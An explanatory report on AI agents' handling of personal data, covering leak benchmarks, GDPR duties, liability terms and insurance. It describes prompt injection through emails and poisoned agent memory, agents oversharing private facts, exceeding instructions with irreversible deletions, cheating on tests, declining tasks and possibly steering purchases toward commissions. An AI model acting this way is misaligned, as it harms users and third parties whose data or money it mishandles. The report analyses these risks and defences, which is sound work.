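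Unless the model runs on the user's own computer, every email the agent opens goes to the company that runs the model. Requiring approval before the agent sends a message doesn't prevent this disclosure. The inbox also contains other people's private information. For example, a search for "fertility" might open a message from a friend about a miscarriage, which the friend never agreed to share with that company.

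AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, recommends limiting the data used in each operation as well as in the task as a whole. When an agent answers email, for example, the part that sends the message needs the recipient's name, but the part that checks the grammar doesn't. The sending part also has no reason to analyse the text. Similarly, the part that writes to a calendar needs only a start and end time.

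### How often agents share too much

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks in working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a software project site. Each task came with a chat, email thread or set of notes that mixed the necessary information with private facts the agent didn't need. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change, and the chat also mentioned that a colleague would soon be away. The agent approved the change and mentioned the absence in its comment.

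Without special instructions, the models leaked something in 10% to 46% of tasks. Writing long text was the main danger. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that called for a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A privacy instruction with worked examples cut the range to 6% to 18%, while task completion fell by two to six percentage points.

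A model's answers to questions about privacy are a poor guide to whether it will leak private facts during a task. When Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether sharing the private facts was acceptable, it scored 89%, yet it leaked them in 46% of the tasks.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent using GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager details from the candidate's background check. Every agent completed at least 93% of its tasks, but their leak rates varied widely.

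| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

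These rates are too high to use as *p* for everyday work. Guo and colleagues wrote requests that invite oversharing, such as one for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked data. The rates are more useful for comparing agents, and they don't show that agents have become more likely to leak data since 2025.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked data in 32.5% of runs, and the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. It leaked at least once in five attempts on 46% of the tasks, compared with the 86% expected if the leaks had been random. A company can find many of these tasks by running each routine task several times on invented records before it connects the real ones. One clean run isn't enough, since on about 14% of the tasks the agent leaked only on a later attempt.

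The agents were most careful with data that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they should have withheld and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Card numbers are also among the easiest of these to replace. In the fertility example, an agent that leaked data at similar rates would probably protect the woman's card number but disclose the appointment, which reveals the medical matter without naming it.

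*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found a similar spread among 15 agents in 117 scenarios, also selected for provoking leaks. Leak rates ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's rate was nearly as low as Opus's, at 18.8%, but it declined 41.9% of the tasks and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

Some of these leaks are debatable. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check a to-do list and send Nora a quick message with what remained. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12 items, including vet and dry-cleaning errands, and Goel and Gurevych counted this as a leak. A human assistant would probably have left out the vet, but the user had asked for the remaining items.

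The simplest remedy tested was an instruction to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate to share with that person, before writing anything. Across three models, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and the share of tasks in which the agent included everything it should have rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate AI filter that edited each message before it went out also reduced leaks, but the share of tasks with everything included fell to 22.5%, because the filter had no information about what the task required and removed necessary details too. The instruction is well worth adding, but a 16% leak rate, even on deliberately hard tasks, is too high when nobody can take the data back.

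### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Those experiments involved no attacker. In real use, an agent may also disclose data because a stranger told it to. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it reads as text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions it should follow. Anyone who knows the woman's email address can send text for her agent to read.

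AEPD recommends a minimum safeguard known as the Rule of 2, which began as a rule for browser security in 2021. Without human supervision, one agent should never have all of these at once:

- exposure to text from sources nobody has vetted
- access to private data
- the power to send messages or change things

An agent that answers email automatically reads outside text, has access to private data, and has the power to act. AEPD's guide says nobody should allow that combination. Removing any one of the three helps. Without outside text, an attacker has no easy way to reach the agent. Without private data, the agent has little worth stealing, and without the power to act, it can't pass on what it has read. Waghmare and Sufi's session tracking applies the same idea by restricting sending once an agent has read data.

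The woman's platform could split the booking between two agents. The first reads her email but can only fill in fixed fields, such as the clinic's name and the referral date. The second enters those fields on the clinic's website and can't open her inbox, so an attacker couldn't make it forward her other emails. A hostile email might still make the first agent enter the wrong clinic name, so she should confirm that field herself.

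The agent's memory needs the same protection. An agent that saves a hostile instruction in its notes may follow it weeks later in an unrelated task. AEPD therefore counts changing the agent's long-term memory as an action and suggests turning memory off for risky work or clearing it regularly.

Answering email well requires an assistant to read strangers' messages, know the user's plans and send replies, so separating these abilities makes it less convenient. A person can instead approve each reply, provided they read it carefully. Separation also doesn't prevent ordinary oversharing, since an agent can send the right clinic more personal data than it needs even when no attacker is involved.

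### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. It generally doesn't apply to someone managing their own affairs, so the woman has no GDPR duties when her agent books the appointment. The clinic and the company that supplies her agent do have duties.

A **controller** decides why and how personal data is used, and a **processor** handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a clinic uses an agent to answer patients, the clinic is the controller and the AI supplier is normally its processor, under a contract that limits what the supplier may do. If the supplier uses patients' emails to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. In an example from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a health centre's agent sends treatment data to an insurer, which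 is a separate controller.

According to *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a January 2026 report by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, an organisation that chooses to deploy an agent remains responsible for the data, even if it can't fully control what the agent does.

Data minimisation means that an organisation may use only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, but asking the organiser about that one employee would avoid exposing anyone else's data. The ICO also warns against giving an agent access to data just because it might be useful later.

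People the ICO consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit an agent's access to personal data. Some argued that agents learn faster and give more personalized results when they have more context. Others suggested that users start with narrow access and widen it as the agent proves reliable. Starting narrow is safer because a user can't take back data the agent has already passed on.

Using health data and some other sensitive categories of data requires an additional legal justification. The ICO points out that an agent may infer such data even when its task doesn't require it. For instance, an employer's scheduling agent might guess from a series of morning absences that someone is having fertility treatment.

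Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Rejecting a prospective tenant may well fall under this rule, while choosing which news to send an employee normally does not.

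Adding a human reviewer at the end doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. The AEPD advises checking whether the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training and information to judge it, freedom from pressure, and enough time for each case. A clerk who approves 200 rejections an hour would struggle to meet that standard. The ICO adds that an agent drawing on many databases might assess a tenant using false information from one of them, and that the error would be hard to trace and correct.

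The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but people can still contest significant automated decisions. The ICO planned to consult on new guidance in 2026, according to Howes Percival's *ICO sounds note of caution on agentic AI*.

People can often require a controller to delete their data, and the controller must normally pass the request on to everyone it gave the data to. Deletion is the closest the law comes to undoing a disclosure, but it removes only records. It is harder when an agent has handled the data, because copies may remain in the agent's memory, its logs and the systems of every service it called. AEPD recommends keeping separate memories for separate purposes, setting deletion dates and having shared components record as little content as possible.

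Emailing one patient's test results to another is a personal data breach, even if no hacker was involved. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. If a clinic's agent sends the wrong results on Friday evening and the clinic notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, the clinic has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report the breach, but the other patient will have had the results since Friday. An alert whenever the agent emails a new address would give the clinic a chance to ask the recipient to delete the email unread.

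Regulators are still working out how these duties apply to agents. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO doesn't intend its report as formal guidance. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the country's Data Protection Commission has recently been in talks with several of them about agents and the training of related models, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026).

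The AEPD's guide recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including sending communications. If this applied to every email, people would get so many approval requests that they would stop reading them. Software that lets the agent write only to named recipients would protect routine messages better and leave people fewer requests to check.

### Can a user let an agent into an account?

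Much personal data is stored in accounts on other companies' websites. A user may want an agent to log in to one of these accounts even if the website's owner objects. US courts are considering this conflict in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping tool in Perplexity's Comet browser. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

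A lower court temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from buying on Amazon for its users. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent.

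Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its August decision, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August decision didn't end the underlying lawsuit.

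The disagreement is partly about whether a customer's permission to use a website depends on how they use it. If an agent is only a tool, it resembles a browser, and customers don't normally ask a shop which browser they may use. Unlike an ordinary browser, though, an agent can misread a page or follow a stranger's instructions while logged in. The appeals court gave weight to the customer's side, saying a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

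The ruling concerned a temporary ban and Amazon's chances of winning under hacking laws, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers bar such agents. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to accept agents. A website may still block them by technical means or close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. A user who needs to keep an account should therefore check the terms before giving an agent the login.

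The user's consent also can't cover everyone whose data is in the account. A shopping account may hold friends' addresses from past gifts, and a family's account with a clinic may show a spouse's test results. The user can let the agent log in, but the spouse may not have agreed to let an AI company read the results.

### Which data tasks to delegate

| Task | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting or summarising the principal's own files, on a system that already holds them | Delegate freely, without the power to send | Nobody new receives the data |
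| Finding a free time in a calendar | Delegate freely | The agent needs only start and end times |
| Sending a referral to a clinic the patient has chosen | Named recipient only | The clinic needs the details, and nobody else does |
| Sending monthly invoices to an accountant | Named recipient only | The content and the address rarely change |
| Telling colleagues about an absence | Named recipients only, with fixed wording | Free text invites an explanation they don't need |
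| Sending medical, financial or staff records to someone new | Let the agent draft, but have a person send | A wrong address is irreversible |
| Posting publicly from private notes | Let the agent draft, but have a person post | Nobody can tell who has read or copied the post |
| Exporting a whole mailbox or customer database | Don't delegate | One mistake exposes everyone in it |
| Rejecting a tenant or job applicant | Don't delegate | The person affected may have a right to a human decision |

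A list of permitted recipients can keep personal data from reaching the wrong people only if the agent can't edit the list. It also has to cover web forms, shared files and calendar invitations, since the agent can send data through any of them. The list doesn't control what the agent sends to a permitted recipient, so sensitive messages also need fixed fields or a limit on which files the agent can attach.

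For the fertility appointment, the woman could let the agent find the referral and fill in the form, but allow it to send information only to the clinic. Software would mark the calendar "Busy" without passing on the agent's description. She could write to her manager herself, which would take less time than checking the agent's message for details it should have left out.

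## Who bears the loss and how that shapes platforms

A traveller whose agent books the wrong flight usually can't recover the fare from the airline or the bank, and most platforms' contracts also make the traveller bear the loss. These contracts, and what insurers will cover, help explain why platforms refuse some tasks and ask for approval so often on others.

### What platforms exclude

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on the day ChatGPT Wallet launched, make users responsible for what the company's agents do and share on their behalf. Users must set suitable limits, review the agent's actions and watch their accounts. If a purchase goes wrong, they must promptly report it to their bank or payment provider. The bank may not help either. Wells Fargo's terms, for example, let it treat an outside agent's requests as the customer's own. If an agent booked a family's flights for the wrong weekend,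 the family could complain to both OpenAI and the bank without either one examining why the agent chose those dates.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, offer the service "as is", with no promise that it is accurate. They exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits and data, and cap OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who pays $200 a month, the cap is $2,400, a little less than the $2,600 the family's flights cost. To recover anything, the family would first have to show that OpenAI had broken a duty that its terms don't exclude.

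Users who don't opt out of arbitration can't join a class action and must bring most claims individually, either to a private arbitrator or in small claims court. For a $900 flight, small claims court is probably the realistic choice.

Business customers get somewhat more. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. It also promises to cover what a customer owes to an outsider (an indemnity), but only for claims that the service infringes intellectual property, so a company whose agent illegally rejects a job applicant isn't covered. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, for shops that supply product listings, are stricter.

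| Who deals with OpenAI | Most that OpenAI owes | Who covers claims by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Neither side promises to |
| **Business** | 12 months' payments, except for indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | OpenAI for intellectual property claims about its services, the customer for claims about its own applications and content |
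| **Merchant** | $1,000 | The merchant indemnifies OpenAI |

xAI's business terms make the customer responsible for everything the customer and its permitted users do in the customer's accounts. That wording was written for people, so a customer could argue that it doesn't cover something an agent did unprompted. OpenAI's clause mentions agents, which rules out that argument. The web hosting company Vercel changed its terms to address actions by AI on a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's own or a tool the customer connected, according to its *Updates to legal terms*. The PocketOS deletion involved the second kind of AI, an agent from one company acting on an account at another.

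Limits like these appear in the terms of 227 of 325 platforms, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, an entry in a database of platform terms.

The law overrides some contract terms that limit liability. Clifford Chance notes that some countries don't let a company exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, or for breaches of certain consumer and data protection rights. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost private data caused by a defect, whatever the contract says. The rules don't cover a wasted airfare or a company's database, so they would not have helped the family or PocketOS. A regulator can also intervene, as Utah did when it stopped Nolla Health from limiting its liability for harm to patients.

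### One faulty update at a travel company

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on OpenAI's models. It pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and promises its customers a refund if the agent books the wrong date. After a model update, the agent misreads dates and buys 200 non-refundable tickets at $900 each before anyone notices.

The airlines keep the fares, and the company refunds its customers $180,000. It then asks OpenAI to pay. For that, it has to show a breach of contract, for instance that the updated model no longer matched its documentation. Even then, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent, the cap limits the claim to $60,000 and the company loses at least $120,000. Whether insurance covers that loss depends on the company's policy.

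Proving the breach may be the harder part. Clifford Chance warns that standard contracts often give customers no right to see an agent's logs or to get the supplier's help investigating. The travel company would know the dates were wrong but might not be able to show why. A large customer may be able to negotiate for access to logs, a higher cap and a wider indemnity, but a small one buying a standard product usually can't.

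If the travel company had made no promise, its customers would have had to show that it broke its contract or, as in *Moffatt*, misled them. If they had booked through their own agents, each would probably have lost $900. The same update can therefore cost a platform's business customer $120,000 or 200 people $900 each, depending on who promised what.

### Assigning the loss by who could prevent it

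Making the principal pay, which is roughly what the contracts do now, is cheap to administer and gives users a reason to write clear instructions, but users can't fix a model that misreads dates. If the platform paid for everything, it would have to cover losses it can't prevent, such as when a user asks for the wrong weekend. A third rule puts each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed developed in 1972.

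*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines these choices using principal-agent theory, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another who can't fully observe or control it. Under US law, a principal may have to compensate an outsider for choosing an agent carelessly (negligent selection) or failing to monitor it (negligent supervision). The duty grows with the risk, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. A company that let a model handle its payments would have trouble defending that choice if the model was known to cheat in half its test runs. These duties protect outsiders and don't help a principal recover its own loss.

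A claim against the supplier may depend on whether a court treats the agent as a product or a service. The maker of a defective product is usually strictly liable, meaning that it pays even if it was careful. The supplier of a service normally pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Software has features of both, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

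The cheapest-preventer rule often favours making the supplier pay, since users may not be able to detect a defect and usually can't fix one. Gabison and Xian worry mainly that suppliers can't foresee every use of their agents and so can't estimate what they would owe. They want courts and legislators to settle who is liable, after which the parties can divide the risk by contract. This follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties with clear rights can reach an efficient arrangement if bargaining costs little. A bank can negotiate a liability cap with OpenAI, but a consumer who clicks "I agree" is bound by the platform's terms unless the law overrides them.

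Wagman also wants to decide in advance who bears the loss, perhaps by asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and compares this to the introduction of chip cards. In the United States, card issuers used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards in shops. From October 2015, if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a shop that could read only magnetic stripes, the loss moved to the shop's side. This gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals, which let them avoid the loss.

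The same approach would put different agent errors on different parties.

| Error | Cheapest preventer, probably | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a shirt when told only to search, and the retailer had received that restriction | Retailer | Check the restriction at checkout |
| The same, but the platform never passed the restriction on | Platform | Block the purchase or send the restriction |
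| The user asks for the wrong weekend | User | Read the dates |
| An update makes the agent misread dates | Model developer | Test the update before release |
| The airline's agent hides the loss of checked bags | Airline | Show the change clearly |

Chip cards were an easy case because a shop either had a chip reader or didn't. People can settle the two shirt cases just as easily from a record, but they can't use one to settle whether a hotel 40 minutes from the beach was a misreading of the request or a reasonable compromise on price.

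The card networks could also impose their rule, because shops and banks both depended on them. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing standards for agent payments will agree on a liability rule, since each would rather someone else bear the loss. Visa and Mastercard could still require merchants to check restrictions, which would deal with the first shirt case. The networks have much less power over how a developer tests its models.

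If agents from different companies contribute to an error, a court that can't separate the causes may hold each company liable for the whole loss and leave them to recover from one another. Gabison and Xian point out that making only the coordinating agent's side pay would give the suppliers of the other agents little reason to improve them.

### Why control is a risky test of liability

An employer's liability for its employees usually doesn't extend to independent contractors, and the test is mainly how much control the hiring party has over the work. Kolt warns that applying this test to AI agents could reward an operator for controlling its agent less. A platform that checks each payment and can stop the agent looks like an employer, while one that hands over the software and never monitors it looks more like a business that hired a contractor, even though it has taken less care.

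The doctrine of negligent supervision partly corrects this, since an operator can be liable for failing to monitor an agent. But the injured person has to prove that reasonable monitoring would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if the operator kept no records.

Kolt doubts that the usual tools for managing human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, will be enough for software that acts at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Visibility bears most directly on the problem of control, because an operator gains less from ignoring what its agent does if others can see it. A court could also judge an operator by the control it could reasonably have had. A platform that could easily have blocked a $5 million transfer would then be liable for not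 doing so, even if it had never built a way to block it.

Blycha and colleagues think operators now have a weak argument when they claim that nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do. Courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. In a lawsuit filed against the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The case may show how much care courts expect of developers.

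### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Many older business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. The industry calls this "silent AI". In August 2026, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and most clients hadn't checked their cover. The law firm Fenwick expects cover to become fragmented as a result (*The End of 'Silent AI'?*).

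Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over coverage. The phrase "arising out of" is a likely cause, because US courts often interpret it as requiring only a loose connection. If a hotel's AI booking agent gives a guest a room that is closed for repairs, and the guest trips on a loose floorboard, an ordinary policy would probably cover the injury. With the exclusion, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI, even though the floorboard caused the fall.

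An agent's mistake can also fall between policies that have no AI exclusion at all.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Difficulty with an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **General liability** | Injury to other people and damage to their property | A wrong booking is neither |
| **Errors and omissions** | Clients' financial losses from professional mistakes | The insurer may dispute that unreviewed software was providing a professional service |
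| **Cyber** | Hacking, data loss and the resulting interruption | An agent with a valid password may not count as an intruder |
| **Crime** | Theft and fraud | Nobody stole anything |

Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) uses the PocketOS deletion as an example, in which no outsider broke in and the token was genuine. A cyber policy that covers only attacks might therefore pay nothing, while one that also covers accidental system failures might pay for the 30-hour outage. Cyber insurers have started adapting their definitions to agents, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

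Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one bad update to a model used by thousands of clients can lead to claims from all of them at once, as in the earlier example of $9 million in wrong flights.

Some companies now sell insurance designed for AI. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. The combination makes sense because an insurer that pays for errors has a reason to prevent them. But Harbor raised only $10 million, so a single $9 million loss would use up nearly all of it. A buyer should ask which larger insurer, if any, backs the policy.

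In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers and so benefits from such concerns, which is a reason for buyers to read these warnings with some care. But if the 92% is even roughly right, insurers would learn little about a company's agents by asking their usual questions about passwords and firewalls.

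Insurers need tests of the agent itself. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This would suit the travel company, whose agent got worse after an update. It might not help a company whose agent makes one disastrous error while its overall accuracy stays the same. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties its cover to a standard called AIUC-1, which requires independent testing of an agent's security, safety and reliability. Tests also need enough trials, because by the 3/n rule, an agent with no failures in 500 trials could still have an expected loss of up to $6 a task if each error costs $1,000.

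### What a $1 fee can pay for

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform charges $1 a task and its agent makes a costly error in 0.5% of tasks. If each error leaves a residual loss of $100, covering every loss costs the platform an average of $0.50 a task, which leaves $0.50 for computing, staff and profit. If the residual loss is $1,000, the average cost rises to $5, and the platform loses an average of at least $4 a task.

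The table shows what the platform could do about the $1,000 errors. A paid reviewer costs $0.25 a task and catches 80% of them. A user who approves each task catches 13.6% of them, the same share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers rejected.

| Platform's choice | Platform's expected cost per task | User's expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every loss | $5.00 | $0 |
| Cover every loss and pay for review | $1.25 | $0 |
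| Cover the first $100 of each loss | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| Cover nothing, but have the user approve | $0 | $4.32 |
| Cover nothing | $0 | $5.00 |

The platform could also refuse the task or raise its fee. Covering every loss without review would require a fee above $5, which a user who saves only $3 worth of time wouldn't pay. Paid review lowers the necessary fee to a little over $1.25 plus running costs, so it is the cheapest way to cover every loss.

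A flat fee can work if most tasks are low-risk. If an error loses either $100 or $1,000, a $1 fee covers the expected losses, before running costs, as long as tasks with $1,000 errors make up no more than 11% of the total. But promising full cover would tend to raise that share, because it is most attractive to people with risky tasks.

These sums fit several choices that platforms have made.

**Narrow task lists.** OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* bar outside apps in ChatGPT from transferring money or carrying out investment transactions. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in May 2026, exclude some travel services because of their high risk of chargebacks. In both cases, one error can cost far more than a small fee would bring in. Licensing and fraud rules may also have influenced these bans.

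ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to approve every purchase, which costs OpenAI almost nothing because the user does the work. In the table, approval saves the user only 68 cents of expected loss. It is worth more to the platform because it creates a record that the user accepted the purchase. That record can protect the platform from liability even when approval is poor at catching errors. Approval also helps prevent fraud, and OpenAI presents it as a security feature. Wagman describes an agent that needs approval for each purchase as only "a faster checkout button", and so expects the requirement to disappear.

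**Paid human review.** By the earlier estimate, a doctor's review of a Doctronic renewal costs more than the company's fee. Moving to monthly samples makes the service affordable whether or not the evidence shows it is safe, which is a good reason for the state, not the company, to make that decision.

Disclaimers reduce the platform's expected cost to zero without preventing any errors. The total loss stays at $5 a task, but users are less likely to notice it because it isn't part of the price. A $1 task with a disclaimer costs the user $6 on average, but it would look cheaper than a competitor's $3 task with full cover.

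### When merchants pay the platform

A platform that can't charge users much may earn money from merchants. OpenAI took no cut of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman expects business models to change. Fees, paid placement or advertising would give the platform a conflict of interest that its users can't see. OpenAI already sells advertising, and its *Terms & policies* list separate terms for advertisers, merchants and wallet users. Neither fact shows that advertising affects what its agents buy.

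Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for under $250. One hotel suits the request and costs $180. A slightly worse one costs $200 and pays the platform a 10% commission. If the agent books the second, the user loses at least $20 and the platform gains $20. The purchase is within the budget, and the user may well approve it without seeing the cheaper hotel. A mandate or an approval screen can't catch this, and a test that counts failed bookings would count this one as successful.

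Financial regulators dealt with a similar problem among brokers and advisers by requiring them to disclose conflicts and act in the client's best interest. Wagman wants similar enforceable standards for consumer agents, as well as independent checks. The fiduciary duty in Senator Warner's bill would be a step towards such standards. Disclosure alone protects people less with agents than with brokers, because people delegate shopping to avoid reading about each option. An auditor could run thousands of identical requests with and without commissions and compare what the agent buys. If commissions shift the results towards worse or more expensive products, the platform is not acting in the user's best interest, even if it discloses the commissions.

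Merchant fees could also pay for better protection. A 2% fee on a $900 flight brings in $18, while the expected loss at a 0.5% error rate is $4.50. A platform could cover every wrong booking from that fee and still keep $13.50 per booking on average, whereas a $1 charge to the user would not cover the expected loss. Charging every airline the same percentage fee would also do little to bias the agent towards any one of them, though it might still bias it towards expensive flights.

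### Would strict liability slow useful services?

Suppose the platform in the $1 example could halve its error rate by spending another $0.50 a task on testing. At $1,000 an error, this would cut the expected loss per task from $5 to $2.50. If the platform has disclaimed all liability, it pays the $0.50 and its users get the whole benefit. It might recover the cost by charging more, but only if users can tell that its agent is safer, and few can measure an error rate. If the platform has to pay for errors, the same spending lowers its own cost from $5 to $3 a task, including the testing. This is the best argument that strict liability would make services safer, and it doesn't depend on the company having good intentions.

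The fee would rise, and some tasks would disappear, as many of them should. A task that saves the user $2 but has an expected loss of $3 does more harm than good, and the disclaimer only hides this. A task with the same expected loss that saves the user $10 would still go ahead.

The argument against strict liability concerns losses that nobody can estimate. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would impede the use of agents if companies had no practical way to manage the risk or insure it. The warning supports their own proposal, a system for registering agents and tracing their actions, but the retreat of insurers makes it credible. Suppose a task is worth $8 and its true expected loss is $3, but an insurer with little data charges $9 to cover it. The platform will drop the task, even though its value exceeds its expected loss by $5. Strict liability might also leave users with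 fewer platforms to choose from, because small companies couldn't absorb the uncertainty as large ones could.

Full cover would also make some users careless, since someone who knows the platform will refund any wrong booking has less reason to check the date.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim from whoever was responsible. Gabison and Xian cite the Act as protecting AI providers from liability, but an insurer can still recover from a manufacturer at fault. A similar rule for agents would get the traveller $900 quickly and leave the argument about logs and model updates to companies that can afford it. But the rule would depend on compulsory insurance, which works for cars because insurers have decades of accident data.

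Legislators could start by making platforms liable for failures that are easy to prove and whose cost is easy to calculate. If a user sets a limit of $120 and the agent spends $210, the platform should refund the difference, even if the user can't show that it was careless. The platform can test for this error thousands of times before launch, and ordinary software can prevent it. Complaints about the agent's judgement, such as a hotel too far from the beach, fit a negligence rule better, because the user's instructions are often part of the cause.
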